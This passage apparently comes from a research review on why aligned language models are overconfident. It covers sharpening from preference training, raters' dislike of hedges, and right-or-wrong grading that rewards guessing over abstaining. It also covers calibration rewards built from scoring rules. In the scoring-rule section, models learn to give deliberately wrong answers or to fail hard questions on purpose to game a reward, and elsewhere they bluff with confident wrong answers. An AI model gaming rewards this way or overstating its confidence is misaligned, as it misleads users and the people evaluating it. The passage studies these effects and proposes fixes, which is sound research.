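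A more direct check is to measure how much of the miscalibration can be removed by adjusting the temperature. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions after RLHF or DPO. They argue that models learn to put too much probability on the chosen answer in each training pair, and then do the same with one lettered option, whether or not it is correct. The four models had ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20. Using the best single temperature for each model reduced the range to between 0.06 and 0.11.

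So adjusting the temperature removed between roughly two fifths and three fifths of the error. If training had only raised a well-calibrated model's probabilities to a fixed power, this adjustment should have removed more. For Olmo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a temperature that more than halved the error on one mix of questions reduced it only from 0.133 to 0.116 on a separate science test. If training had only sharpened the model's output, the same temperature should have worked on both.

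The four models aren't a random sample either. Xiao and colleagues picked them partly because they were badly calibrated, and note that Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B did decently in their tests. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the problem is universal.

Another of their results supports the side-effect account. They fine-tuned the four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, which cut the calibration error of the Llama-based model from 0.195 to 0.024. They then had GPT-4 compare free-form answers from before and after the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models won between 46% and 62% of the comparisons, so removing the overconfidence did little harm to their general quality. If judges had been rewarding that overconfidence, the fine-tuned models should have lost more often. This is a weak test, though, because GPT-4 read only prose answers and never saw the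 probabilities the models gave to lettered options.

Some models' probabilities are too concentrated for raising the temperature to be a practical remedy. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to produce A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. On some tasks of this kind, the log-odds between its two most likely answers exceeded 14. Reducing such a gap to 70/30 would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

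Jang and colleagues also found that they could control the strength of the effect. They took the difference in weights between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and added increasing amounts of it to the base model. The average probability of the model's top answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. However, the task was drawing random samples on request, not answering factual questions, and the difference in weights reflects SFT as well as preference training. The experiment supports sharpening as a general effect of turning a base model into an assistant, but it can't show that the reward calculation above is the mechanism.

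### The argument from style

The case from style concerns whether a model writes "I think", which the argument so far doesn't address. Users mostly want short, direct, useful answers, and many hedges are clutter. A reader who asks for the boiling point of water gains nothing from "I believe it may be around 100 °C at sea level". Raters are right to mark down the long hedging answers that Ouyang and colleagues complained of.

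In the approval model from the learned-persuasion account, this dislike of clutter amounts to a positive hedging penalty $h$ even if $c = 1$. Whether the dislike is reasonable depends on how informative the hedges are. If a model is right 75% of the time and hedges half its answers at random, "I think" carries no information, and deleting it improves the text. Hedges are worth keeping if they mark the answers that are less likely to be right. The hedges that Zhou and colleagues studied did so to some extent, so dropping all of them would remove some information.

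Even so, a preference for plain answers that is right for most questions can remove hedges from the questions that need them. In an invented example, four fifths of training prompts are easy, and on these raters prefer the plain version of an answer 75% of the time. The rest are hard, and on these raters prefer the hedged version 70% of the time. If the reward model can't distinguish easy prompts from hard ones, it learns the overall preference for plain answers, $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 66\%$, and sets the reward gap between plain and hedged answers at about 0.66. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that began by hedging half its answers would hedge about one in 760 at the optimum, on easy and hard questions alike, even though raters usually preferred hedges on the hard ones. A reward model that recognised hard questions would avoid this failure, so the argument depends on how poorly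 the reward model separates hard questions from easy ones.

It is hard to tell from preference data alone whether a model's directness is a good habit or a bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) explains why. It splits the score a model gives an answer into a part for the answer itself and a tilt towards some attribute of its presentation. If two versions of an answer differ only in that attribute, raters' choices reveal only the sum of the model's tilt and the raters' bias. Separating the two requires a reference point from outside the comparisons, such as the starting model or an explicit requirement on the output. For hedges, a natural requirement would be that they appear more often on answers that are more often wrong.

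### What neither part explains

Sharpening explains extreme token probabilities, but it doesn't favour any particular tone. It strengthens whichever tone the starting model and the ratings already favour, so it can explain missing hedges only if there was already a preference for plain answers. A model with more extreme probabilities also doesn't have to sound certain, since it could still write "probably" at 92.7%.

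A preference for a brief, direct style can't explain why a model says it is 95% sure of a wrong answer, because "I'm 60% sure" is just as short and direct. A general preference for confident wording could explain it, but that goes beyond a dislike of clutter.

Combining the two parts might fill the gap. If a model could read its own probabilities and reported them faithfully, sharpening from 70% to 92.7% would make it say "93% sure" without any rater having been deceived. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that models needn't work this way. GPT-4o accurately described the 70/30 split when asked, even though its own samples were all A. The prompt in that test contained the figures, which made them easy to describe. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o to estimate how Americans had answered 100 survey questions, its direct description was also much closer to the real results than the pooled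 answers of simulated respondents, with an average error of 0.22 against 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can thus retain information about how answers are distributed even when its samples no longer show it, so a sharpened model might still be able to report the original 70%.

### A side effect can mislead as well as a tactic

Overconfidence can mislead readers even if it is a side effect. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on about 90% of plain answers and 10% of hedged ones. At those rates, if a model got 700 of 1,000 answers right, readers would rely on about 270 wrong answers with plain wording and about 30 with hedged wording. Readers are misled just as much whether the model dropped its hedges because raters then missed more errors or because raters found hedges tedious.

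The same rates also give a reason to prefer plain answers. Hedging all 1,000 answers would prevent 240 mistakes but send people to look up about 560 more answers that were right. Which wording is better depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a wasted search. A rater scoring answers one after another has little reason to make that comparison for someone asking about a drug dose.

The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. More careful raters would do little to reduce sharpening, which occurred in the worked example even though the raters were perfect. Rescaling the probabilities would help with sharpening but wouldn't reliably bring back hedges. Developers would have to bring those back by changing what they ask raters and example writers to treat as good style, at least on hard questions.

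### What the side-effect account predicts

If sharpening is the cause, token probabilities should become overconfident under any reward that favours the answers a model already tends to give. Overconfidence should grow as training moves the model further from its starting point. It should be greatest on questions where the model was initially moderately confident, and nearly absent where it was split almost evenly between answers or close to certain. A single temperature setting should correct most of the overconfidence across subjects, and sharpening should preserve the ranking of answers from most to least certain. Xiao and colleagues' 2025 results count against the strictest version of the temperature prediction.

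The style argument instead makes predictions about wording. Hedges should disappear equally from right and wrong answers, and as much from arithmetic, where raters can check the result, as from obscure history, where they mostly can't. Simply asking the model to show uncertainty should bring many of them back, because it would still have the underlying information and would have lost only a habit of phrasing. If hedges disappear mainly from wrong answers that raters fail to catch, a preference for directness can't be the whole cause.

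## The case that overconfidence comes from grading answers only as right or wrong

A wrong answer on an exam usually scores zero, the same as a blank, so a student who doesn't know the answer can only gain by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers test language models in the same way and so encourage them to guess. The paper is about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. In one example, the open model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

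Some of these errors start in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that is missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like these, a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could replace such errors with "I don't know", and the third explanation is about why it often doesn't.

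### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none. Answering is therefore better even if $p$ is only 1%. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response to a right-or-wrong grader, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers are right.

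The approval model from the learned-persuasion account gives the same result. "I don't know" never earns approval, so the hedging penalty $h$ is 1. A program that checks every answer catches every error, so the error-catching rate $c$ is also 1. The threshold $1-h/c$ is then 0, and the language model does best by answering everything. This explanation requires no human rater and no overlooked mistakes, so it is a rival to learned persuasion.

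Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, which developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Language models grade four of the ten benchmarks and may occasionally accept a wrong answer as right. On those four, a bluff can succeed as the learned-persuasion account describes, except that the rater is a language model instead of a person.

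*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answers almost everything and gets over three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains much more and makes far fewer errors, but it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy because it gets slightly fewer questions right.

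### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and stating the rule in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, because a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. On average, answering then earns

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, but its own formula yields 3, the figure in the 2026 version.) An answer that is 70% likely to be right scores $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ on average, so the model should abstain.

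| Chance the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t=0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |

Test designers have long used such penalties, including on earlier versions of the American SAT. The proposal differs in stating the threshold openly and building it into benchmarks that developers already care about. Without a stated threshold, graders could disagree about whether a model that answers at 70% confidence is too cautious or too reckless. A separate hallucination test would do little to discourage guessing while many other benchmarks still reward it.

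A single penalty affects only whether a model answers. At $t=0.75$, answering is the better choice at both 76% and 99% confidence, and the model doesn't have to state its confidence level.

### What a right-or-wrong reward does to confidence

Developers also use right-or-wrong grading in training. They usually train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) state in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning uses this kind of reward.

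The model in the earlier example, which splits its probability 70/30 between answers A and B, is right more often if it always answers A. The reward is therefore highest when the model puts all its probability on A, which makes it 100% confident and 70% accurate. For answer probabilities, the grading account largely matches the sharpening account, since a correctness-only reward is one of the rewards that sharpen them. But sharpening alone doesn't explain why models fail to abstain.

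When a grader checks only whether an answer is right, "A, and I'm 70% sure" earns the same reward as "A, without a doubt". The model therefore has no incentive to overstate its confidence or to state it accurately. If its stated confidence rises during such training, the cause must be a side effect of learning to answer.

### Rewards that score stated confidence

Developers can include stated confidence in the reward, but the obvious way of doing so encourages overconfidence. Suppose a model that states confidence $q$ earns $q$ points if it is right and $1-q$ if it is wrong. With a 70% chance of being right, it averages 0.58 points if it states 70% and 0.70 if it states 100%. If $p$ is the chance of being right, the average is $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, which increases linearly with $q$ whenever $p$ is above one half, so the model does best by claiming certainty.

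The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking forecasts, instead deducts the squared gap between $q$ and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average deduction is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The stated confidence $q$ affects only the first term, which is zero if $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so the average loss is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. At $p = 0.7$, the average loss is 0.21 points for a stated confidence of 70% and 0.30 for 100%.

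Used alone, the Brier score allows an unwelcome strategy. The term $p(1-p)$ is also zero at $p=0$, so a model can avoid every deduction by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prevent this by keeping the point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier deduction from it. The average reward becomes

$$p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is still highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with accuracy, the model does best by choosing its most likely answer and stating the true probability that it is correct. Damani and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

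*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build rewards of this kind from Kalai and colleagues' penalties. Suppose the grader draws a threshold $t$ at random, counts the model as answering only if its stated confidence $q$ is above $t$, and deducts $t/(1-t)$ for an error. If the grader draws low thresholds more often than high ones, with density $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ on average and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, which is exactly the RLCR reward. Because this reward averages over the whole range of penalties, a model has to state its confidence accurately at every level.

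### Training with and without confidence scoring

Damani and colleagues trained two copies of a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining information from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the evidence was often incomplete. They trained one copy with a correctness-only reward and the other with RLCR, then tested both on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions from other areas.

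| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The apparent improvement in calibration on HotpotQA after correctness-only training comes from a 23-point rise in accuracy. An ECE of 0.37 at 63% accuracy, or 0.46 at 54%, is what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. The base model's average stated confidence can't have been above about 93%, so training seems to have pushed stated confidence almost to the maximum. This made calibration worse on the other question sets, where accuracy hardly changed. Stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

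A program graded these answers by comparing strings, so the rise can't be due to persuasion. It is less clear that right-or-wrong grading explains all of the overconfidence. The base model already stated far too much confidence before it was trained with any reward. The correctness-only copy also never had to state its confidence until the tests after training. The model usually commits to an answer while reasoning. Damani and colleagues blame this for inflated answer probabilities, and it might inflate the stated confidence too. A KL penalty would have slowed any sharpening, but they trained without one.

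RLCR nearly eliminated expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects, where ECE was still 0.21. In a second experiment on maths problems, ECE was 0.26 with the correctness-only reward and 0.10 with confidence scoring.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic one, which gives a model $\log q$ if its answer is right and $\log(1-q)$ if it is wrong. The average score, $p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q)$, is highest at $q=p$, where its slope, $p/q-(1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero. This rule penalizes confident wrong answers much more than the Brier score does. A model that is wrong after stating 99% loses 4.6 points instead of 0.98. One that is wrong after stating 100% would lose infinitely many, so the researchers keep the stated confidence slightly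 above 0% and below 100%.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the give-up strategy by keeping the model's answer fixed and training only the confidence it states afterward, on a scale from 0 to 10. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which got 63% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions right, with an ECE of 0.35. Two fixes to preference-based reward models left the ECE at 0.33 and 0.36. Measuring agreement among repeated samples, which needs no training, gave 0.11. They report that training with the logarithmic reward substantially improved calibration, including on tasks the model hadn't trained on.

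Tan and colleagues compared many rewards under the same conditions. They trained three small models, with between about 2 and 4 billion parameters, on up to four sets of maths and reading questions, and in most tests sampled 16 answers per question. The results for Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with missing sources show how much the balance between accuracy and confidence matters:

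| Reward | Average reward if $q=p$ | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $p$ | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier deduction (as in RLCR) | $p^2$ | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier deduction | $2p^2-p$ | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Brier deduction alone | $-p(1-p)$ | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier deduction alone, the model stopped giving right answers altogether, as expected from the algebra. Doubling the deduction makes the average reward negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so the model gains by deliberately failing questions it would probably get wrong. Accuracy accordingly fell by more than half on hard questions and by about a sixth on easy ones.

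The correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident models in the comparison. On maths problems, the RLCR reward left Qwen 2.5 well calibrated, while a reward that penalised overconfidence only very lightly left it almost as overconfident as a reward with no confidence scoring did. The other models and datasets mostly showed the same trend, except for Qwen 3 (4B) on one maths set, where many answers were in an invalid format. Tan and colleagues say that rewards that don't favour giving up leave accuracy largely unchanged, but one such reward cut Qwen 2.5's accuracy on easy problems in that maths set from 53% to 33%.

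These experiments are better evidence for how to fix overconfidence than for what causes it. Rewarding accurate confidence should correct overconfidence whatever its cause, including overconfidence learned from human raters. The runs that rewarded only correctness are more informative about the cause, and they suggest that rewarding only correctness leaves existing overconfidence in place and can add to it.

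### Recent frontier models

Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on SimpleQA with the scoring rule written into each question. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. At a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, but fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right. The researchers ran the models on default settings and don't present the test as a controlled comparison between them.

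The evidence for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is second-hand. The website Live in the Future reports that the model got 57% of questions right on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the firm Artificial Analysis, the highest score at the time. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining, which implies roughly 38 wrong answers and 5 abstentions per 100 questions. If those figures are right, the model with the best accuracy score also guessed often, a combination that right-or-wrong grading favours.

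Both tests measure a model's willingness to answer, but neither measures how sure the model would say it was if asked. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers' own reports rarely provide this information. Developers have released newer models since these tests, and the results may not hold for them.

### Too sure on hard tests, too unsure on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test of stated confidence. The researchers registered their plan in advance and gave six sets of questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

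The average combines very different results from different tests. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, of which they got only 59% right. All except the small Llama-3.1-8B were underconfident on science trivia and on SAT reading questions. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

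Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a test, LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty alone. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true probability. For the one-year margin, the models gave a probability of 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they gave 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%.

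A model can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones without any incentive to exaggerate. Suppose it states 80% confidence on every question because it can't tell hard ones from easy ones. It is underconfident by 15 points on an easy test where it gets 95% right, and overconfident by 30 on a hard test where it gets 50% right. A model whose confidence varies with difficulty, but not enough, shows a milder form of the same pattern. So some of the overconfidence that researchers report comes from their choice of difficult tests. A reward that raised every stated figure would not by itself explain why models are too unsure on easy questions.

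A result from LifeEval also fits poorly with the grading account. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. Their stated confidence also correlated much more strongly with the true probabilities (0.94 against 0.48). If correctness-only training were the main cause of overconfidence, the reasoning models should have done worse, because they are normally trained that way.

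The comparison is inconclusive because the two groups differ in size and in other parts of their training, and a chain of reasoning may help a model estimate its own chances. The difficulty of LifeEval's questions is also easy to judge, since guessing an age at death within one year is clearly harder than guessing it within 20. The life tables may also have been in the models' training data. An obscure factual question gives far fewer clues about how likely the model is to be wrong.

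### Models older than these rewards

Language models were overconfident before correctness-only rewards spread with reasoning models. The best-known case is GPT-4, from 2023. Its calibration on multiple-choice questions worsened during RLHF, according to an OpenAI chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint.

Kalai and colleagues can reply that right-or-wrong grading influences models even when it isn't the training reward. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, and most benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The 2026 version illustrates this with a safeguard in which the model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors on all four frontier models, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty for errors, the safeguard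 improved the score.

This shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older model that guessed more.

The reply also explains some kinds of overconfidence better than others. Choosing between models by accuracy favours those that guess, so it could account for older models that rarely said "I don't know". But it doesn't favour a blunt model over one that hedges, because a right answer on a multiple-choice test earns full marks either way. It also can't explain a change within a single training run. Leng and colleagues saw stated confidence cluster at the top of the scale when SFT models went through PPO or DPO, and no one was choosing between models by benchmark score during those runs.

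Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make a weaker claim that fits the older models better. They argue that developers optimise what they measure and rarely measure calibration, so training can damage it unnoticed. That would explain why developers released overconfident models, but preference training itself must have damaged the older models' calibration.

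## Do raters reward confidence or only punish hedging?

If preference training itself damaged the older models' calibration, the ratings behind it are an obvious possible cause. Raters can prefer assertive answers to hedged ones because they are too trusting and miss errors (a low error-catching rate $c$) or because they dislike hedges (a high hedging penalty $h$). More time and better sources would make raters less trusting but would not change their dislike of hedging.

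### Errors that crowdworkers missed

Hosking and colleagues tested raters' credulity by changing the tone of model answers without telling them. Five models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. The researchers instructed the models to sound authoritative and persuasive in some answers, and cautious and uncertain in others. They asked for simple language in a third group of answers and complex language in a fourth, and added no instruction for the rest.

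One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex the answers were. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models really made, so the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which each side found an error:

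| Hidden instruction | Factual error, crowdworkers | Factual error, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Unassertive | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

An inconsistency is a statement that misrepresents the request, such as a summary that changes a figure from the article.

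Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in unassertive answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in them. The unassertive answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Complexity made little difference to the crowdworkers, who marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones.

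Dividing the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers' gives a rough ceiling on $c$, because crowdworkers can't have caught more errors than they marked. For factual errors the ceiling is 0.57 in unassertive answers, 0.21 in ordinary answers and 0.09 in assertive ones. With $c$ at 0.09, raters would approve an assertive answer 91% of the time even if it was certain to be wrong. Hedging could then raise approval only if the penalty for the hedge itself was less than nine percentage points.

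The inconsistencies are more informative, because crowdworkers could check them against the request on their screen. Even for these, the ceiling for assertive answers is 0.13. The instructions also told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 per pair of answers, which gave them little reason to spend long on each. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which suggests they typically spent under three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two texts.

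These rates don't show why tone matters. A confident tone may make raters less watchful, so they miss real errors, or an unsure tone may lead them to mark errors that aren't there. In the second case, a hedged answer loses approval even if it is right, so the effect belongs to $h$. To separate the two effects, we would have to compare the crowdworkers' marks with the researchers' marks on each answer.

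The samples are also small. The researchers' percentages correspond to about 12 factual errors in 59 ordinary answers, 6 in 48 unassertive ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Crowdworkers found errors at a lower rate than the researchers did, by 16 percentage points on ordinary answers, 5 on unassertive ones and 22 on assertive ones. By a rough calculation, the difference between any two of these gaps has a standard error of about eight points. The 17-point difference between assertive and unassertive answers is therefore probably real, but the 6-point difference between assertive and ordinary answers could easily be due to chance.

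The "experts" in this comparison were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing and could see the tone of every answer they checked. They acknowledge that their judgements aren't strictly unbiased.

### A correlation with several possible causes

Hosking and colleagues also found that answers rated more assertive got higher quality scores. The correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.53 between complexity and quality. They don't settle whether raters like assertive answers or good answers come across as assertive.

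The wording of the question makes the second possibility more plausible. The third group of crowdworkers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a correct, complete answer is usually more persuasive than a poor one.

An earlier experiment in the same paper showed that raters' overall impression of an answer can affect how they judge its accuracy. The researchers included some answers to a different prompt. These should have been no less accurate than the others, and the instructions asked crowdworkers to judge truth regardless of the request, but crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them.

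Refusals may have inflated the correlation too. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals lowered quality scores more than any other kind of error in the earlier experiment. The instruction could also change the substance of answers that weren't refusals. When Cohere's Command model was given the cautious instruction and asked for a sloe gin recipe, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could mark that answer down for its content alone.

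The average quality scores are more informative than the correlation. Answers written under the assertive instruction scored only slightly higher than ordinary answers, while unassertive answers scored lowest. We would expect this asymmetry if raters mostly punish hedging.

### What raters chose in preference data

Zhou and colleagues examined choices that developers had used to train an open reward model. Their four datasets included comparisons published by OpenAI and Anthropic. Strengtheners were slightly more common in the texts raters rejected than in those they chose (2.95% against 2.72%), and so were hedges (5.02% against 4.47%). If raters rewarded confidence, strengtheners should have been more common in the chosen texts.

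The researchers also compared the styles in pairs. Raters liked plain text best, then text with a strengthener, then hedged text. They chose plain text 9% more often than text with a strengthener. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with a strengthener.

That last preference may help explain why most of the chat models tested in the same paper used more strengtheners than hedges, even though raters don't favour strengtheners over plain text. Most of the prompts in that test asked the models to mark their certainty, which discouraged plain answers. If a model has to choose between "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure", the preference data favour "I'm certain".

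The preferences are mild. If "9% less often" means that raters chose the hedged text 45.5% of the time and the plain text 54.5%, the reward gap between them is about 0.18. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that initially hedged half its answers would still hedge about 14% of them at the optimum.

The comparisons also don't fit on a single scale. If plain text beats strengthened text by 9 points and strengthened text beats hedged text by 8, plain text should beat hedged text by about 17, nearly twice the reported figure. Each comparison uses different pairs of texts, with different questions and content, so the figures must reflect more than wording.

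Accuracy is one likely confounder. When Zhou and colleagues tested chat models, hedged answers were right much less often than answers with strengtheners. If the texts in the preference data follow the same pattern, a rater who cared only about accuracy would also reject hedged texts more often. The preference data may therefore overstate $h$. One of the four datasets is also labelled as synthetic, so some of the choices may not have come from people.

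### Why a plain answer sounds confident enough

The user study in the same paper helps reconcile these results with the rater experiment. Adding a strengthener to a plain reply raised people's reliance on it only from 86% to 89%, while adding a hedge cut reliance by 77 percentage points. If raters read answers in a similar way, they have little reason to reward a strengthener, because the plain reply already sounds sure.

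The assertive answers that Hosking and colleagues collected didn't need strengtheners to sound assertive either. When instructed to be assertive, Command began its reply with "Sure! Here's a recipe for sloe gin" and listed the ingredients, which is a plain statement in the other paper's terms. The assertiveness scale therefore seems to run largely from hedged to plain, and raters in both papers preferred plain answers.

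The average for hedges covers a wide range. Only 4% of people relied on a reply that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", but 44% relied on "I think it's", 64% on "I believe it's" and 84% on "It's most likely". A model could therefore express mild doubt and still have most people rely on its reply.

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. The heuristic is sensible for listeners who have no other evidence, as long as confident speakers are right more often than hesitant ones. But speakers can exploit it if they face no penalty for sounding sure. Among people, the penalty often comes later, when listeners discover that a confident adviser was wrong and trust that adviser less.

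Zhou and colleagues studied this kind of discovery in a game. Three more groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. In each round they saw a trivia question and Marvin's full answer, decided whether to rely on it, and then got feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up.

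In one version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. Players relied on 81% of the strengthened answers in those rounds, although only 66% were right. The paper calls this overreliance. Under the game's scoring, though, an answer with a 66% chance of being right is worth relying on, so a player who knew nothing about capitals would have scored best by relying on every strengthened answer.

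The effect on later rounds is better evidence of harm. These players averaged only 86% accuracy in the last 30 rounds, even though Marvin's markers were perfectly reliable by then. Players in another version, where Marvin had hedged five right answers early on, recovered to 98%. Misplaced confidence made people worse at using reliable markers later, while misplaced hedges did little lasting damage. The exact figures deserve some caution because the groups were small and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to filter out careless ones.

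*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), cites a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers were right, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. Preference training doesn't give raters feedback on the model's accuracy unless the developer arranges it, so the model isn't penalized for sounding sure when it's wrong.

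### Taste on questions without a right answer

If people dislike hedging as a matter of taste, they should dislike it even where there are few facts to get wrong. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on this because it excludes questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

Their method looks for patterns in preference data without specifying them in advance. For each pair of answers, it turns both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then breaks the difference into 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

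Several of the features they found concern directness. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. PRISM and Community Alignment contain conversations about people's values, and the Reddit data record which replies the site's users preferred.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14% |
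| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the reader's preferences and circumstances | +1% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8% |
| PRISM | Declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14% |

The HH-RLHF result looks like a substantial hedging penalty, and missed factual errors are unlikely to explain much of it. But the feature combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting the question. A reply that deflects is less useful than one that answers with a caveat, so raters can fairly penalize it. The effects are also correlations, as Movva and colleagues point out, so other qualities of the answers may explain them.

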